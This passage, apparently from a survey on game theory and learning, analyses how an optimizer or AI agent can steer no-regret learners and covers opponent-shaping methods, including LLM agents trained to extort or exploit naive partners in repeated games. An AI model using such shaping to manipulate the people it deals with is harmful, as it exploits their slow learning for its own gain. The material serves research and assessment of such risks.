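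*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* proposes a measure called polytope swap regret, which is based on how much the learner could have gained by swapping one plan for another, where a plan sets an action for every type and counts as a single choice. If this regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the optimizer gets no more than the Stackelberg value of the Bayesian game. But with 3 actions and 10 types there are 59,049 plans, so many that the paper's bound on regret, ignoring constants, is uninformative for roughly the first 650,000 rounds.

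According to *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026), Arunachaleswaran and colleagues improved on this in 2025 by showing that keeping a related measure, profile swap regret, low is necessary and sufficient for protection in a broad class of games that includes Bayesian games. They also found efficient algorithms that do this, although computing profile swap regret from a record of play is hard. An assessor might therefore be able to trust such an algorithm without being able to check its results directly.

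People who bargain nearly always have private information, such as how much they need a deal today, which game theorists call their type. Guarantees for games with fixed and known payoffs therefore probably overstate how well a learner in their position is protected.

### Several learners facing one optimizer

An optimizer that faces several no-regret learners cannot always reach its Stackelberg value. *Playing against no-regret players* shows that if the learners have no internal regret, a close relative of swap regret, the optimizer can still commit to one strategy and earn about what it would get if they settled on the correlated equilibrium that is worst for it. A correlated equilibrium is a joint pattern of play in which no player would gain by consistently replacing one of its actions with another.

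Collina and colleagues prove that low swap regret for each learner does not protect the learners as a group. In their example, the optimizer chooses 0 or 1 in each round, and each of two learners earns 1 by choosing the same number as the optimizer. The optimizer earns 1 whenever the learners choose differently from each other. Both learners use the Blum–Mansour method, with independent random draws.

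If the optimizer alternates between 0 and 1, neither number gets ahead, so each learner keeps choosing almost at random and they differ in about half of the rounds. Under any fixed strategy, even a fair coin toss, one number tends to get ahead by chance, and both learners then lean toward it and differ less often. Alternating therefore earns the optimizer more than any fixed strategy would. The advantage guaranteed by the proof is only about 0.00001 per round, but it does not shrink as the game gets longer. Beating the best fixed strategy against these particular algorithms is also a stricter standard than beating the Stackelberg value.

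Learners can protect themselves jointly if they coordinate their algorithms in advance. Collina and colleagues propose a scheme that works without shared random numbers or knowledge of the optimizer's payoffs, although the learners must know one another's payoffs. Each learner can also detect when others abandon the scheme and fall back on a no-swap-regret algorithm. But the learners must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, which is computationally hard in general. The paper proves that no fast algorithms can give such protection in all games unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. For repeated auctions of a single item, researchers have found fast methods.

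This problem arises when one action, such as a posted price or a platform rule, affects many learners at once. If the agent instead bargains with each customer separately, can choose each demand independently, and has a payoff that is the sum over all customers, then each customer is in a two-player game and the problem does not arise.

The table summarizes which guarantees are enough in each situation.

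| Situation | Sufficient guarantee | The optimizer's long-run limit |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs add up to a constant | No external regret | Stackelberg value |
| Learner has two actions | No external regret | Stackelberg value |
| Learner has three or more actions | No swap regret | Stackelberg value |
| Learner has private information | No polytope or profile swap regret | Bayesian Stackelberg value |
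| Several learners | Coordinated algorithms | Best fixed strategy against them |

### How slowly protection can arrive

These guarantees concern the long run. For a no-swap-regret version of exponential weights, Hartline bounds average swap regret by 2h√(k ln k / T). In the three-action game the learner's payoffs range from −1 to 1, so h is 2, and after 1,000 rounds the bound is 0.23 per round. Since C is 2, this limits the optimizer to 0.46 per round above the Stackelberg value, about half of what it earned against the unprotected learner. The limit falls to 0.05 after about 84,000 rounds. Two automated bidders might play that many in a day, but a person who deals with an agent once a day would need more than 200 years. These are worst-case figures, and a given learner may do much better.

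Learners gain protection most slowly when they have little at stake and the optimizer has a lot. Hartline illustrates this with a game in which the optimizer earns 1 if it plays Up while the learner plays Left, and nothing otherwise. The learner earns a small amount, say 0.01, by playing Right against Up, and nothing otherwise. The Stackelberg value is 0, because a learner who expects Up chooses Right. But if the optimizer always plays Up and the learner always plays Left, the optimizer earns 1 per round while the learner's regret is only 0.01 per round.

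Suppose the learner uses exponential weights, set up for payoffs between 0 and 1 and a game of 28,000 rounds. Its regret bound is 0.01 per round, which is too loose to rule out any outcome in this game. If the optimizer plays Up in every round, the learner chooses Left in about a third of the rounds on average, so the optimizer earns roughly 0.34 per round. The optimizer doesn't need to vary its play to earn this, because the learner responds slowly to a small difference in payoffs. The same could happen to a person who barely cares about the terms of each small transaction with a company that cares about the total.

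### What the guarantees leave open

All of these results limit the optimizer to what it could earn by commitment, but in the 4-or-6 game commitment already earns it the better convention. A learner with no swap regret that faces a constant demand for 6 learns to demand 4, so it ends up with the worse convention even though its swap regret stays low. The guarantees therefore don't protect the learner from the kind of steering that matters most in a division game.

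The reason is that both kinds of regret take the other side's actions as given. If the learner had held out, the agent might have given way, but neither measure counts this possibility. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, propose an alternative that does. Let J(p, q) be the learner's total expected loss when it follows strategy p and the other players follow strategy q, where both strategies can depend on the history of play. Then:

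Repeated policy regret = J(p, q) − min over p′ of J(p′, q)

If the learner changes its strategy from p to p′, the others respond to its new behavior in all later rounds. In the version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that Liu and colleagues use, players who minimize external regret end up defecting and earn 0.2 each per round. Two players who use tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move, earn 0.6 each. Tit-for-tat has high external regret, because defecting against a partner who always cooperates would have earned more. It has low repeated policy regret when the partner also uses tit-for-tat, because the partner would have retaliated against defection.

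No learner can keep this kind of regret low against every opponent. Liu and colleagues prove that low regret is possible only if the comparison strategies change slowly over time and neither they nor the opponents react strongly to the distant past. An agent that permanently penalizes an early concession would violate the second condition. Even when the conditions hold, the learner faces a harder optimization problem than in ordinary regret minimization, and the general method relies on a procedure that may be too slow in practice.

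An assessor cannot conclude that a person got a good deal just because their record of play has no swap regret. The assessor would learn more by running the same agent against a simulated partner who holds out and seeing whether the agent eventually concedes.

### Delegating to a learning algorithm

Software can keep separate records for each action and choose at random with the right probabilities, which is hard for a person. Someone who uses a no-swap-regret algorithm to deal with an AI agent would gain the protection described above, provided there are enough rounds and they tell the algorithm accurately what each outcome is worth to them. Many standard algorithms are mean-based and lack this protection. A trained neural network generally comes with no such guarantee either, even if it is sold as a learning agent.

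It also matters who supplies the algorithm. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, give the example of advertisers who enter their preferences on a website and let the platform's software bid for them. That software might serve the auctioneer better than the advertiser, but Kolumbus and Nisan would then expect another company to offer software that serves advertisers better.

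They mainly ask what users should tell their agents, and often it is not the truth. In one example, two firms let no-regret algorithms decide how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus total output, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. If both firms report this cost truthfully, each earns 1/36, or about 0.028, per round. If one firm reports a cost of 3/8 instead, its algorithm produces more and the other firm's algorithm responds by producing less. The first firm's profit rises to 1/32, or about 0.031, while the honest firm's falls to 1/64, or about 0.016.

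The false report works as a commitment because it makes the firm's algorithm behave as if high output were more profitable than it is, and 1/32 is exactly what the firm would earn by publicly committing to its best output. Kolumbus and Nisan prove a general result for games in which one player, like the row firm in the earlier duopoly, has an action that is always best for it. That player's user gains by misreporting if commitment would earn the player more than the equilibrium does and the software allows a wide enough range of reports.

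When both users misreport, the result depends on the game. In the example with two firms, each does best to report a cost of 2/5 if the other does the same, and each then earns 1/50, less than they would have earned by being honest. In a variant of matching pennies, one user can raise their payoff from 1/5 to 1/3 by misreporting while the other is honest. But when both report strategically and neither can gain by changing their report, they earn the same as if both had told the truth.

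The 4-or-6 game has several equilibria, so these theorems do not cover it, but the same reasoning applies. If a person truthfully tells a no-regret algorithm that a share of 4 is worth 4, the algorithm will get them 4 against an agent that always demands 6. If they say that a share of 4 is worse than nothing, the algorithm will always demand 6. This gets the person the better convention when the partner learns from experience, even if the partner learns much faster. But if the other agent is equally committed to demanding 6, the person earns nothing in any round, and the algorithm will not report a problem because it has no regret under the values it was given.

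## Finding the best steering schedule under noise and uncertainty

An optimizer whose only goal is the Stackelberg value can quickly compute the best commitment by solving linear programs, a standard type of optimization problem.

Using a schedule that beats commitment, such as playing Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500, requires much more from the optimizer. It must know the learner's payoffs, learning method and past experience, as well as when the game will end. It must then find a good schedule among a vast number of possible ones.

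### Steering as a path

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* treats the search as a control problem, in which a planner moves a system from one state to another. The state is the mean-based learner's running total for each action. Only the differences between totals matter, so N − 1 numbers describe the state of a learner with N actions.

In the three-action game, Right always earns the learner 0, so the state consists of Left's and Mid's leads over Right. Each round of Top adds 0.1 to Left's lead and takes 1 from Mid's. Each round of Bottom takes 1 from Left's lead and adds 1 to Mid's. The learner plays Right in the region where both leads are negative. Elsewhere it plays Left or Mid, whichever is further ahead. The table shows how the state moves through these regions under the Top-then-Bottom schedule.

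| After round | Left's lead | Mid's lead | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Starting point |
| 500 | 50 | −500 | Inside the Left region |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | Border between Left and Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | Border between Right and Mid |

The optimizer profits only while it crosses the Right region, and the game ends just as it reaches Mid.

The paper proves that in a long game against any mean-based learner, an optimizer can get arbitrarily close to the average payoff of the best path, and that no schedule fixed in advance can guarantee more against all such learners. Two facts simplify the search. The learner's response stays the same within a region, so the optimizer can replace any sequence of moves there with one steady mixture. Doubling the length of every phase also leaves the optimizer's average payoff unchanged.

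The paper also conjectures that the best path takes one of two forms. The first starts from zero and takes at most N steps, each in a different region, as the two-step Top-then-Bottom path does. The second takes at most N steps from some state back to the same state or to a larger multiple of it, so that the optimizer can repeat the path indefinitely.

This conjecture appears to still be open. In October 2026, *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* included among its unsolved problems the closely related question of when short repeating schedules are enough. A proof would not necessarily make planning fast. For any given order of the learner's responses, a linear program can find the best mixtures and durations, as *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) shows for employment contracts. But for paths that start from zero, the number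 of possible orders grows from 15 when the learner has 3 actions to 9.9 million with 10 actions and more than 6 quintillion with 20.

### How hard the computation is

Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, gave the first hardness result for this problem. Their learner always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimizer's best payoff against this learner in a reasonable time. But their proof only shows that it is hard to tell whether the optimizer's best total is T or T − 1, a difference of one unit over the whole game.

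Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, proved the much stronger result that in some games against a learner using exponential weights, every fast planning method falls short of the best schedule by a fixed amount per round. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* extends this to a wide class of mean-based learners and to optimizers that may randomize in every round.

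Its proof builds a game around a network of points and links. Each point stands for a learner's action that can give the optimizer a payoff. The optimizer must first prepare the action, using some rounds to make it attractive to the learner, and can then collect payoffs until the action's total payoff to the learner has fallen back. Each link stands for another action, which gives the optimizer nothing and becomes more attractive whenever the optimizer prepares either of the two linked points. If the optimizer prepares both, the learner switches to the link's action. The optimizer therefore needs a large set of points with no links between them, and finding one is a well-known hard problem. The bounds in the proof imply that no fast method can guarantee even 30% of the best payoff in these games.

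These games are artificial, and their number of actions grows with the number of rounds. The best schedule is much easier to find in small games. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies learners whose next choice depends only on how often the optimizer has played each action. The optimizer can build a table of the best total payoff for every combination of counts. With two actions for the optimizer, three for the learner and 1,000 rounds, this takes roughly 12 million steps, which a computer can do easily. It would take about 10³³ steps if each had ten actions.

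The difficulty of planning also depends on the type of learner. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that, when one side's gain is the other's loss, planning is hard against a learner that always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. Against a no-regret learner in such a game, the optimizer can play its best response to the learner's current probabilities. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* shows that this falls short of the best schedule by at most the learner's regret.

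An agent that cannot find the best schedule may not lose much. Ahmadi and colleagues compared the best schedule with commitment in 500 randomly generated games per setting. When the players' interests were not directly opposed, the average gain over commitment was consistently small. In the 4-or-6 game, the best schedule gains nothing over commitment, so the difficulty of planning does not protect a person there.

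### A simple schedule and an unknown end

Some practical problems have simple solutions. Guruganesh and colleagues consider an employer who pays a bonus when a project succeeds and a worker who follows a mean-based rule. In their example, a success is worth 1 to the employer.

| Worker's choice | Cost to the worker | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 0 |
| Half effort | 1/6 | 1/2 |
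| Full effort | 1/2 | 1 |

The employer's best constant bonus is 2/3, which is just enough for full effort. It keeps 1/3 per round, or 400 over 1,200 rounds. It can earn more by offering slightly more than 2/3 for 600 rounds and then nothing. When the bonus stops, the worker's record still favors working. Full effort now loses 1/2 per round and half effort only 1/6, so the worker drops to half effort and stays there until the end. The employer earns about 200 in the first half and 300 in the second, while the worker gains 100 in the first half and loses it in the second.

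Guruganesh and colleagues prove that a schedule of this shape is optimal whenever the employer pays the worker a share of the proceeds, and that finding the best one requires checking only a few candidates. In some cases the worker also ends up better off than under the best constant contract. With more complicated contracts, this shape is not always best. In one example, the employer earns at most 0.753 per round with it and at least 0.764 with another schedule. Guruganesh and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can find the best schedule in general.

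The employer's plan depends on knowing that the relationship will last 1,200 rounds. If it lasts longer, the worker's past gains are used up and, without a bonus, the worker soon stops making any effort. The employer can offer a bonus of just over 1/3 from then on, which keeps the worker at half effort and earns the employer about 1/3 per round, as the best constant contract does. The employer's lead over that contract therefore stays at 100, which is 25% of the contract's total earnings after 1,200 rounds, 12.5% after 2,400 and 2.5% after 12,000.

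Guruganesh and colleagues prove that this limit is general when the employer pays a share of the proceeds. For any percentage advantage over the best constant contract, no schedule can guarantee that advantage at every possible end date if the range of dates is wide enough. The employer earns the extra profit by using up the worker's good experience, which it has to pay to rebuild. If varying the bonus would raise profit at all when the end date is known, the employer can still guarantee a smaller advantage over a narrower range of dates.

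An optimizer that misjudges when the game will end can earn less. In the three-action game, an optimizer that expects 1,000 rounds has earned nothing if the game stops after 500. If the game continues past 1,000 rounds and the optimizer keeps playing Bottom, it loses 2 in each extra round.

### Noise and wrong payoffs

Real learners also misremember or misjudge what their actions would have earned. In *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) ask whether such errors protect the learner. They study games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, such as a penalty kick. The learner sees the total each action would have earned, with random errors, and adjusts less and less as the game goes on.

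The optimizer can still gain despite the errors. Under the conditions studied, an optimizer that always uses the same strategy gains at most a fixed amount, however long the game lasts, but one that alternates between two strategies can keep gaining from the learner's adjustments without seeing the errors. With a standard learning rate, the total gain grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so a game 100 times as long yields about ten times as much. Another method exploits the learner's average response to the noise, but it requires the optimizer to estimate that response accurately.

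These results do not cover games like the three-action game, where the possible gain is larger. In that game the leads are in the hundreds, so random errors of a few units would only shift the learner's switching times slightly. Schedules that depend on exact ties are far more fragile. Ahmadi and colleagues describe a game in which the learner chooses the only action that gives the optimizer a payoff after the totals of all its other actions have returned exactly to zero, and not before. With five actions for the optimizer and seven for the learner, this can take 12,901 rounds, and a small error in the learner's totals could prevent it.

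Wrong payoff estimates do more damage than random errors because their effect adds up. Suppose the optimizer believes that Left earns the learner 0.1 against Top, when it actually loses the learner 0.1. The learner then plays Right during the first 500 rounds, and the optimizer loses 1,000. The optimizer earns the 1,000 back over the next 500 rounds, so it ends with 0 instead of 900. It can detect the mistake early, because the learner plays Right when the plan predicts Left.

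### An unknown learner

An optimizer that doesn't know the learner's payoffs may try to infer them from its choices. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* proves that this cannot always work, even if the optimizer knows that the learner uses a no-regret algorithm and that only two sets of payoffs are possible. For any method, some no-regret learner keeps the optimizer well below the Stackelberg value in one of the two cases.

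Knowing more about the learning rule can solve this problem. The paper shows that an optimizer can spend a small share of the rounds estimating the learner's payoffs and then commit to a strategy that leaves a margin for error. This approach works, for example, when the learner has two actions and always shifts toward the one that is currently better. It also works for a family of gradual learning rules if the optimizer knows how large the learner's steps are.

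The learners that are easiest to exploit can be the slowest to reveal their payoffs. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game in which the number of rounds needed to find the best commitment grows exponentially with the number of actions against a mean-based learner, but only polynomially against any no-swap-regret learner. A mean-based learner responds to its whole history, so the optimizer may need many rounds to change that history enough to run a new test.

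The optimizer may also not know the learning rule. Ahmadi and colleagues consider an optimizer that has a list of possible rules, each using only the last m rounds. If the rules involve no randomness, the optimizer can eliminate wrong candidates one at a time. With ten candidates and m = 20, this takes up to about 200 rounds, ignoring constants.

If the rules involve randomness, the optimizer can try the schedule designed for each candidate and gradually favor those with the highest payoffs. This guarantees about half of the best possible payoff, minus an amount that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. For payoffs between 0 and 1 and the same ten candidates, half of the best payoff over 1,000 rounds is at most 500, and the amount subtracted is about 450, again ignoring constants. Over 100,000 rounds, half of the best payoff is at most 50,000, and the amount subtracted is about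 4,500. The method also needs an action that gives both sides a payoff of zero and clears the learner's memory when repeated. An agent dealing with a person may not have such an action.

Committing to a fixed demand in a division game avoids most of these problems. An agent that always demands 6 needs to know only that the person learns from experience and prefers 4 to nothing. It needs to know more about the person to predict how long they will hold out.

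### A learner that forgets

The Top-then-Bottom schedule depends on the learner's long memory. People's memories fade, which limits the gain. Suppose the learner's totals shrink by 1% in every round before it adds the new payoffs, which corresponds to a memory parameter of 0.99. After a long run of Top, its totals settle at about 10 for Left, −100 for Mid and 0 for Right. After n rounds of Bottom they are:

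Left: 110 · 0.99ⁿ − 100

Mid: 100 − 200 · 0.99ⁿ

Left falls below 0 after 10 rounds, and Mid rises above 0 after 69. In between, the learner plays Right for 59 rounds and the optimizer earns 118. If the learner had perfect memory, a longer run of Top would increase this gain, but here it would make almost no difference.

To repeat this strategy, the optimizer has to bring the learner back to Left. After 69 rounds of Bottom, Left's total is about −45, and it takes 170 rounds of Top to raise it above 0. The optimizer loses 2 in each of these rounds, or 340 in all, so it loses a net 222 in every full cycle.

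Stopping the Bottom phase earlier doesn't make the cycle profitable. The learner's memory is a weighted running average of the optimizer's past actions, and the learner plays Right only while Bottom makes up between one eleventh and one half of that average. So from the time the learner leaves Left until it returns, the optimizer can play Bottom in at most half of the rounds in which the learner plays Right. In those rounds, the optimizer earns 2 when it plays Bottom and loses 2 when it doesn't, so it can't come out ahead.

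The next table shows how these amounts depend on memory. The last column is for the 4-or-6 game. It shows how much the agent gives up to teach a person who has long seen it demand 4 and whose memory fades at the same rate.

| Memory lost per round | Single gain from Top-then-Bottom | Cost of returning the learner to Left | Cost of teaching in the 4-or-6 game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 34 | 16 |
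| 1% | 118 | 340 | 164 |
| 0.1% | about 1,200 | about 3,400 | about 1,600 |

A longer memory raises the optimizer's one-time gain in the three-action game because the learner takes longer to notice that Mid has become its best action. For a similar reason, it also raises the agent's loss from teaching in the 4-or-6 game. The agent takes that loss only once and then keeps the better convention, whereas the optimizer cannot profitably repeat its gain.

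## Training an agent to shape its partner's learning

A developer who can't work out a good steering schedule can let an agent find one through practice. In opponent shaping, the developer trains the agent to steer its partner's learning in a direction that favors the agent. Despite the name, the partner doesn't have to be a rival, and the same methods can help two sides coordinate.

In these experiments, each player has a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. A player learns by changing its parameters, the numbers that determine these probabilities. Many of the experiments use the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Two naive learners usually end up defecting.

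### LOLA looks one update ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first method, LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the agent and its partner, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected payoffs. A naive learner changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁ while θ₂ stays the same. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is a naive learner about to take one such step, and tries to raise the V₁ that will result from that step. With one parameter on each side, its update is:

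Change in θ₁ = δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

Here δ is the agent's step size, and η is the step size it assumes for its partner. The first term is the naive learner's update. In the second term, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ is what the agent gains from a small increase in the partner's parameter, and ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ is how the agent's parameter affects the partner's incentive to make that increase. Their product is positive when raising θ₁ would shift the partner's next step in the agent's favor.

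In the 4-or-6 game, let each parameter be the probability of demanding 6, and let both start at one half. The first term is then −1, so a naive agent shifts toward 4. In the second term, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ is −3, because the agent loses when its partner demands 6 more often. The other factor is −6, because the agent's demands for 6 make the partner less inclined to demand 6. Ignoring δ, the total is −1 + 18η. If the LOLA agent assumes that its partner learns quickly enough (η above 1/18), it shifts toward 6, while a naive partner shifts toward 4. The agent thus teaches strategically without planning a schedule.

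In Foerster and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, players earn −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. Two naive learners averaged −1.98. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. When a LOLA agent met a naive learner, it earned −1.28 and the naive learner earned −1.54. The naive learner did worse than the LOLA agent but better than it would have against another naive learner.

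LOLA needs to know its partner's payoffs and parameters. Foerster and colleagues also tested agents that had to infer the parameters from the partner's behavior. In the test game, players collect colored coins, and taking a coin of the other player's color hurts that player. LOLA agents with full access to the parameters chose their own color about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for agents that had to infer them.

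### M-FOS and SHAPER learn from many updates

LOLA also looks only one update ahead. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) introduced M-FOS, which can steer a partner over a long series of updates without knowing its learning rule. M-FOS treats the partner's whole course of learning as one larger game. In each move of this game, the agent chooses the policy it will use for the next episode, which is a fixed number of rounds of the ordinary game. After each episode, the partner updates its policy by its own rule and the agent chooses again. At the end of the series, which has 100 steps in the simplest games, the training algorithm adjusts the agent toward choices that led to a higher total payoff. The process then repeats with a new partner.

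The agent doesn't need a formula for its partner's learning because it is trained on the effects of many of the partner's updates. In the simplest games, however, Lu and colleagues let the agent observe its partner's current policy, which would not be possible with a human partner. They also built a version that observes only past play.

M-FOS exploited naive learners much more successfully than LOLA did. In the prisoner's dilemma it discovered extortion, a strategy that takes most of the gains from cooperation. It also learned to exploit LOLA agents. To get two M-FOS agents to cooperate, Lu and colleagues first trained them against naive learners and then gradually replaced those opponents with other M-FOS agents. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) also notes that training against naive learners commonly produces exploitation, while training M-FOS agents against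 each other produces reciprocity.

M-FOS uses one component to play the game and another to steer the partner. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) introduced SHAPER, which combines the two in a single neural network with a memory. The network reacts to recent moves within an episode, as tit-for-tat does. Its memory also carries over between episodes, so it can track how the partner's behavior is changing. The network's parameters change only at the end of a trial, which is a series of episodes.

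### Advantage Alignment multiplies two advantages

LOLA's second derivatives are expensive to compute for large networks, and estimates of them from play are noisy. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, replace them with a product of advantages. A player's advantage in a round is how much higher its expected future payoff is after that round's actions than it is on average in the same situation. The method assumes that the partner tries to maximize its own payoff and chooses actions more often the more it expects to earn from them. The agent then learns as if its advantage in round t were:

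A*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ · S(t) · A₂(t)

S(t) = Σ γ^(t−k) · A₁(k), summed over all earlier rounds k

A₁ and A₂ are the advantages of the agent and its partner, β sets the strength of the shaping, and γ is a discount factor. S(t) measures how well the recent rounds went for the agent.

Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and the agent's advantages were 2 in the last round and 1 in the round before. S(t) is then 0.9 · 2 + 0.81 · 1 = 2.61. The agent considers an action with an advantage of −1 for itself and 2 for its partner. The adjusted advantage is −1 + 0.9 · 2.61 · 2, or about 3.7, so training makes this generous action more likely. If the two earlier advantages had been −2 and −1, the adjusted advantage would be about −5.7, and training would make the action less likely. The agent learns to reward its partner after good rounds and withhold rewards after bad ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, the resulting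 strategy closely resembles tit-for-tat.

Duque and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, LOLA's update can also be written as a product of advantages. They also prove that the extra term is zero when the players are in a Nash equilibrium. In the 4-or-6 game, Advantage Alignment would therefore not move an agent out of a convention that gives it 4.

Advantage Alignment extends to more than two players by adding a shaping term for each partner. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a simulation in which companies and investors decide how much to spend on limiting climate change. It produced the highest total wealth of the methods compared, but the researchers had to make mitigation spending 70 times as effective as in the original simulation to create a conflict between private and shared interests.

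### Shaping between language models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted the approach of M-FOS and SHAPER to language models. In their method, ShapeLLM, both players are copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google. A trial has five episodes of 20 rounds. The partner is a naive learner that sees only the previous round and updates its parameters after every episode. The shaper sees the previous round and a running count of each outcome in the trial, and it updates only when the trial ends. After training, each pair played 100 more games of 20 rounds.

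In Chicken, players earned 2 each if both swerved and −5 each if both went straight. If only one went straight, that player earned 3 and the other 1. As in the 4-or-6 game, there are two conventions in which each player always takes the same action, and each convention favors a different player. When two naive learners trained together, every run settled on one of these conventions, and each player averaged 2.00 across runs. With a shaper, the runs consistently reached the convention that favored the shaper, which earned 2.98 while its partner earned 1.01.

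The table adds the other games and the Stackelberg value of a single round, calculated from the payoffs. In Stag Hunt, players earn 4 each if both hunt stag and 1 each if both hunt hare, but a player who hunts stag alone earns nothing.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper, partner | Stackelberg value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 | 4 |
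| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 | 1 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 | 0 |

In Stag Hunt, 90% of runs without a shaper ended with both players hunting hare. The shaper helped both sides by moving play to the better convention. Garcia Segura and colleagues also tried a prisoner's dilemma in which the shaper earned 6 instead of 3 when both cooperated. With this reward, the shaper steered its partner to lasting cooperation, and the partner's average payoff rose from 1.00 to 2.86. So whether shaping harmed the partner depended on what the shaper was rewarded for.

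The shaper also had more information than its partner. To test whether this explained its success, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes so far in the current episode. This made almost no difference in the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies. In Chicken, the better-informed player averaged 2.60 and the other player 1.38, but the better-informed player had gone straight more often from the start. When the researchers changed the letters that stood for the other player's actions, that player started out more aggressive and earned 3.00, while the better-informed player earned only 1.00. A shaper facing a partner with the changed letters earned 2.99.

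### Why these results do not contradict the no-regret theorems

A player can't average more than the Stackelberg value against a no-regret learner if the learner has only two actions or the game has a constant total payoff. The shaper's results in Chicken and Stag Hunt are within this limit. A program that always went straight in Chicken, or always hunted stag in Stag Hunt, could earn about as much as the shaper once its partner had learned to respond. But the shaper exceeded the limit by almost 3 in the prisoner's dilemma and by almost 1 in matching pennies.

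The partner's high regret explains this result. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 when only one player defects. The shaper could have averaged 3.96 only if its partner cooperated in nearly 99% of rounds. The partner would have earned 1 more in each of those rounds by defecting, given the same moves by the shaper. Its regret was therefore about 0.99 per round, whereas a no-regret learner's regret per round shrinks toward zero.

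In matching pennies, the partner lost more than 99% of rounds. Always playing the better of its two actions would have earned at least 0, so its regret was at least 0.99 per round. To lose that often, it must have become almost perfectly predictable.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper averaged 3.96 per round, more than it could have earned against a best-responding partner even by committing to a policy that punishes defection. Players in a repeated game choose whole policies, not single actions, so the shaper could have made such a commitment, and this raises the limit on its earnings. But a partner that always defects earns at least 1 per round whatever the shaper does, so any partner that best-responds must earn at least that much. When the partner averages 1, the shaper can average at most 3⅔. The shaper's actual partner earned only a tenth of what it could have guaranteed itself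 by always defecting.

The scores come from games played after training, when neither side was learning. But the partner's play had already moved close to these outcomes during training, so it had many updates in which to correct its mistake. It may have failed to do so because it almost always cooperated and so had little data on what defection would earn. A human partner might notice the losses sooner or stop playing.

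In Chicken, even a no-regret partner would have learned to swerve against a shaper that always went straight. That makes the Chicken result the most relevant to conventions, although the prisoner's dilemma result is more dramatic.

### Which side is fast

The shaper in these experiments changes its rule for responding to its partner slowly. It updates its parameters once for every five updates by its partner. In Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, its learning rate, which scales the size of each update, is also only a tenth of its partner's. But within a trial, it receives new information after every round and can react in the next one without waiting for a parameter update.

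Slowness alone might explain the Chicken result. With these payoffs, swerving is better whenever the other side goes straight more than one seventh of the time. If both sides start by going straight half the time, both shift toward swerving, and the slower one gets the better convention, as in the Red King effect. The test with extra information did not address this, because both players in it learned at the same rate. A better control would be a naive learner that updates as rarely as the shaper and in equally small steps. If that learner also earned nearly 3, there would be little reason to think the shaper was modeling its partner.

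Slowness is less likely to explain the other two exploitative results. In the prisoner's dilemma, a slow naive learner would still learn to defect and would earn 1. In matching pennies, the shaper's learning rate was more than twice its partner's, although the shaper still updated less often.

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether an agent gains by changing its behavior over time. The paper's method, DUOS, trains a neural network as the agent's learning rule. After each match of 20 rounds, the network adjusts the agent's policy using only the agent's own payoffs and the moves it has seen. By the end of 50 matches of the prisoner's dilemma, a naive partner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and the agent in 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues reran the series with the agent using its final policy from the first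 match onward, the partner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds.

The agent had therefore succeeded by changing its policy as its partner learned. It updated as often as its partner did, so slow updates were not essential. But keeping a fixed policy can be enough to steer a partner toward a convention like those in Chicken or the 4-or-6 game. The same replay would help an assessor distinguish these two kinds of steering.

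### Partners that adapt without retraining

Language models can also adapt to what has happened so far in an interaction without changing their parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied whether an agent can exploit this kind of learning. They first trained a sequence model, the type of network that underlies language models, to play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against many fixed strategies. The model learned to identify its opponent's strategy and find a good response during the game.

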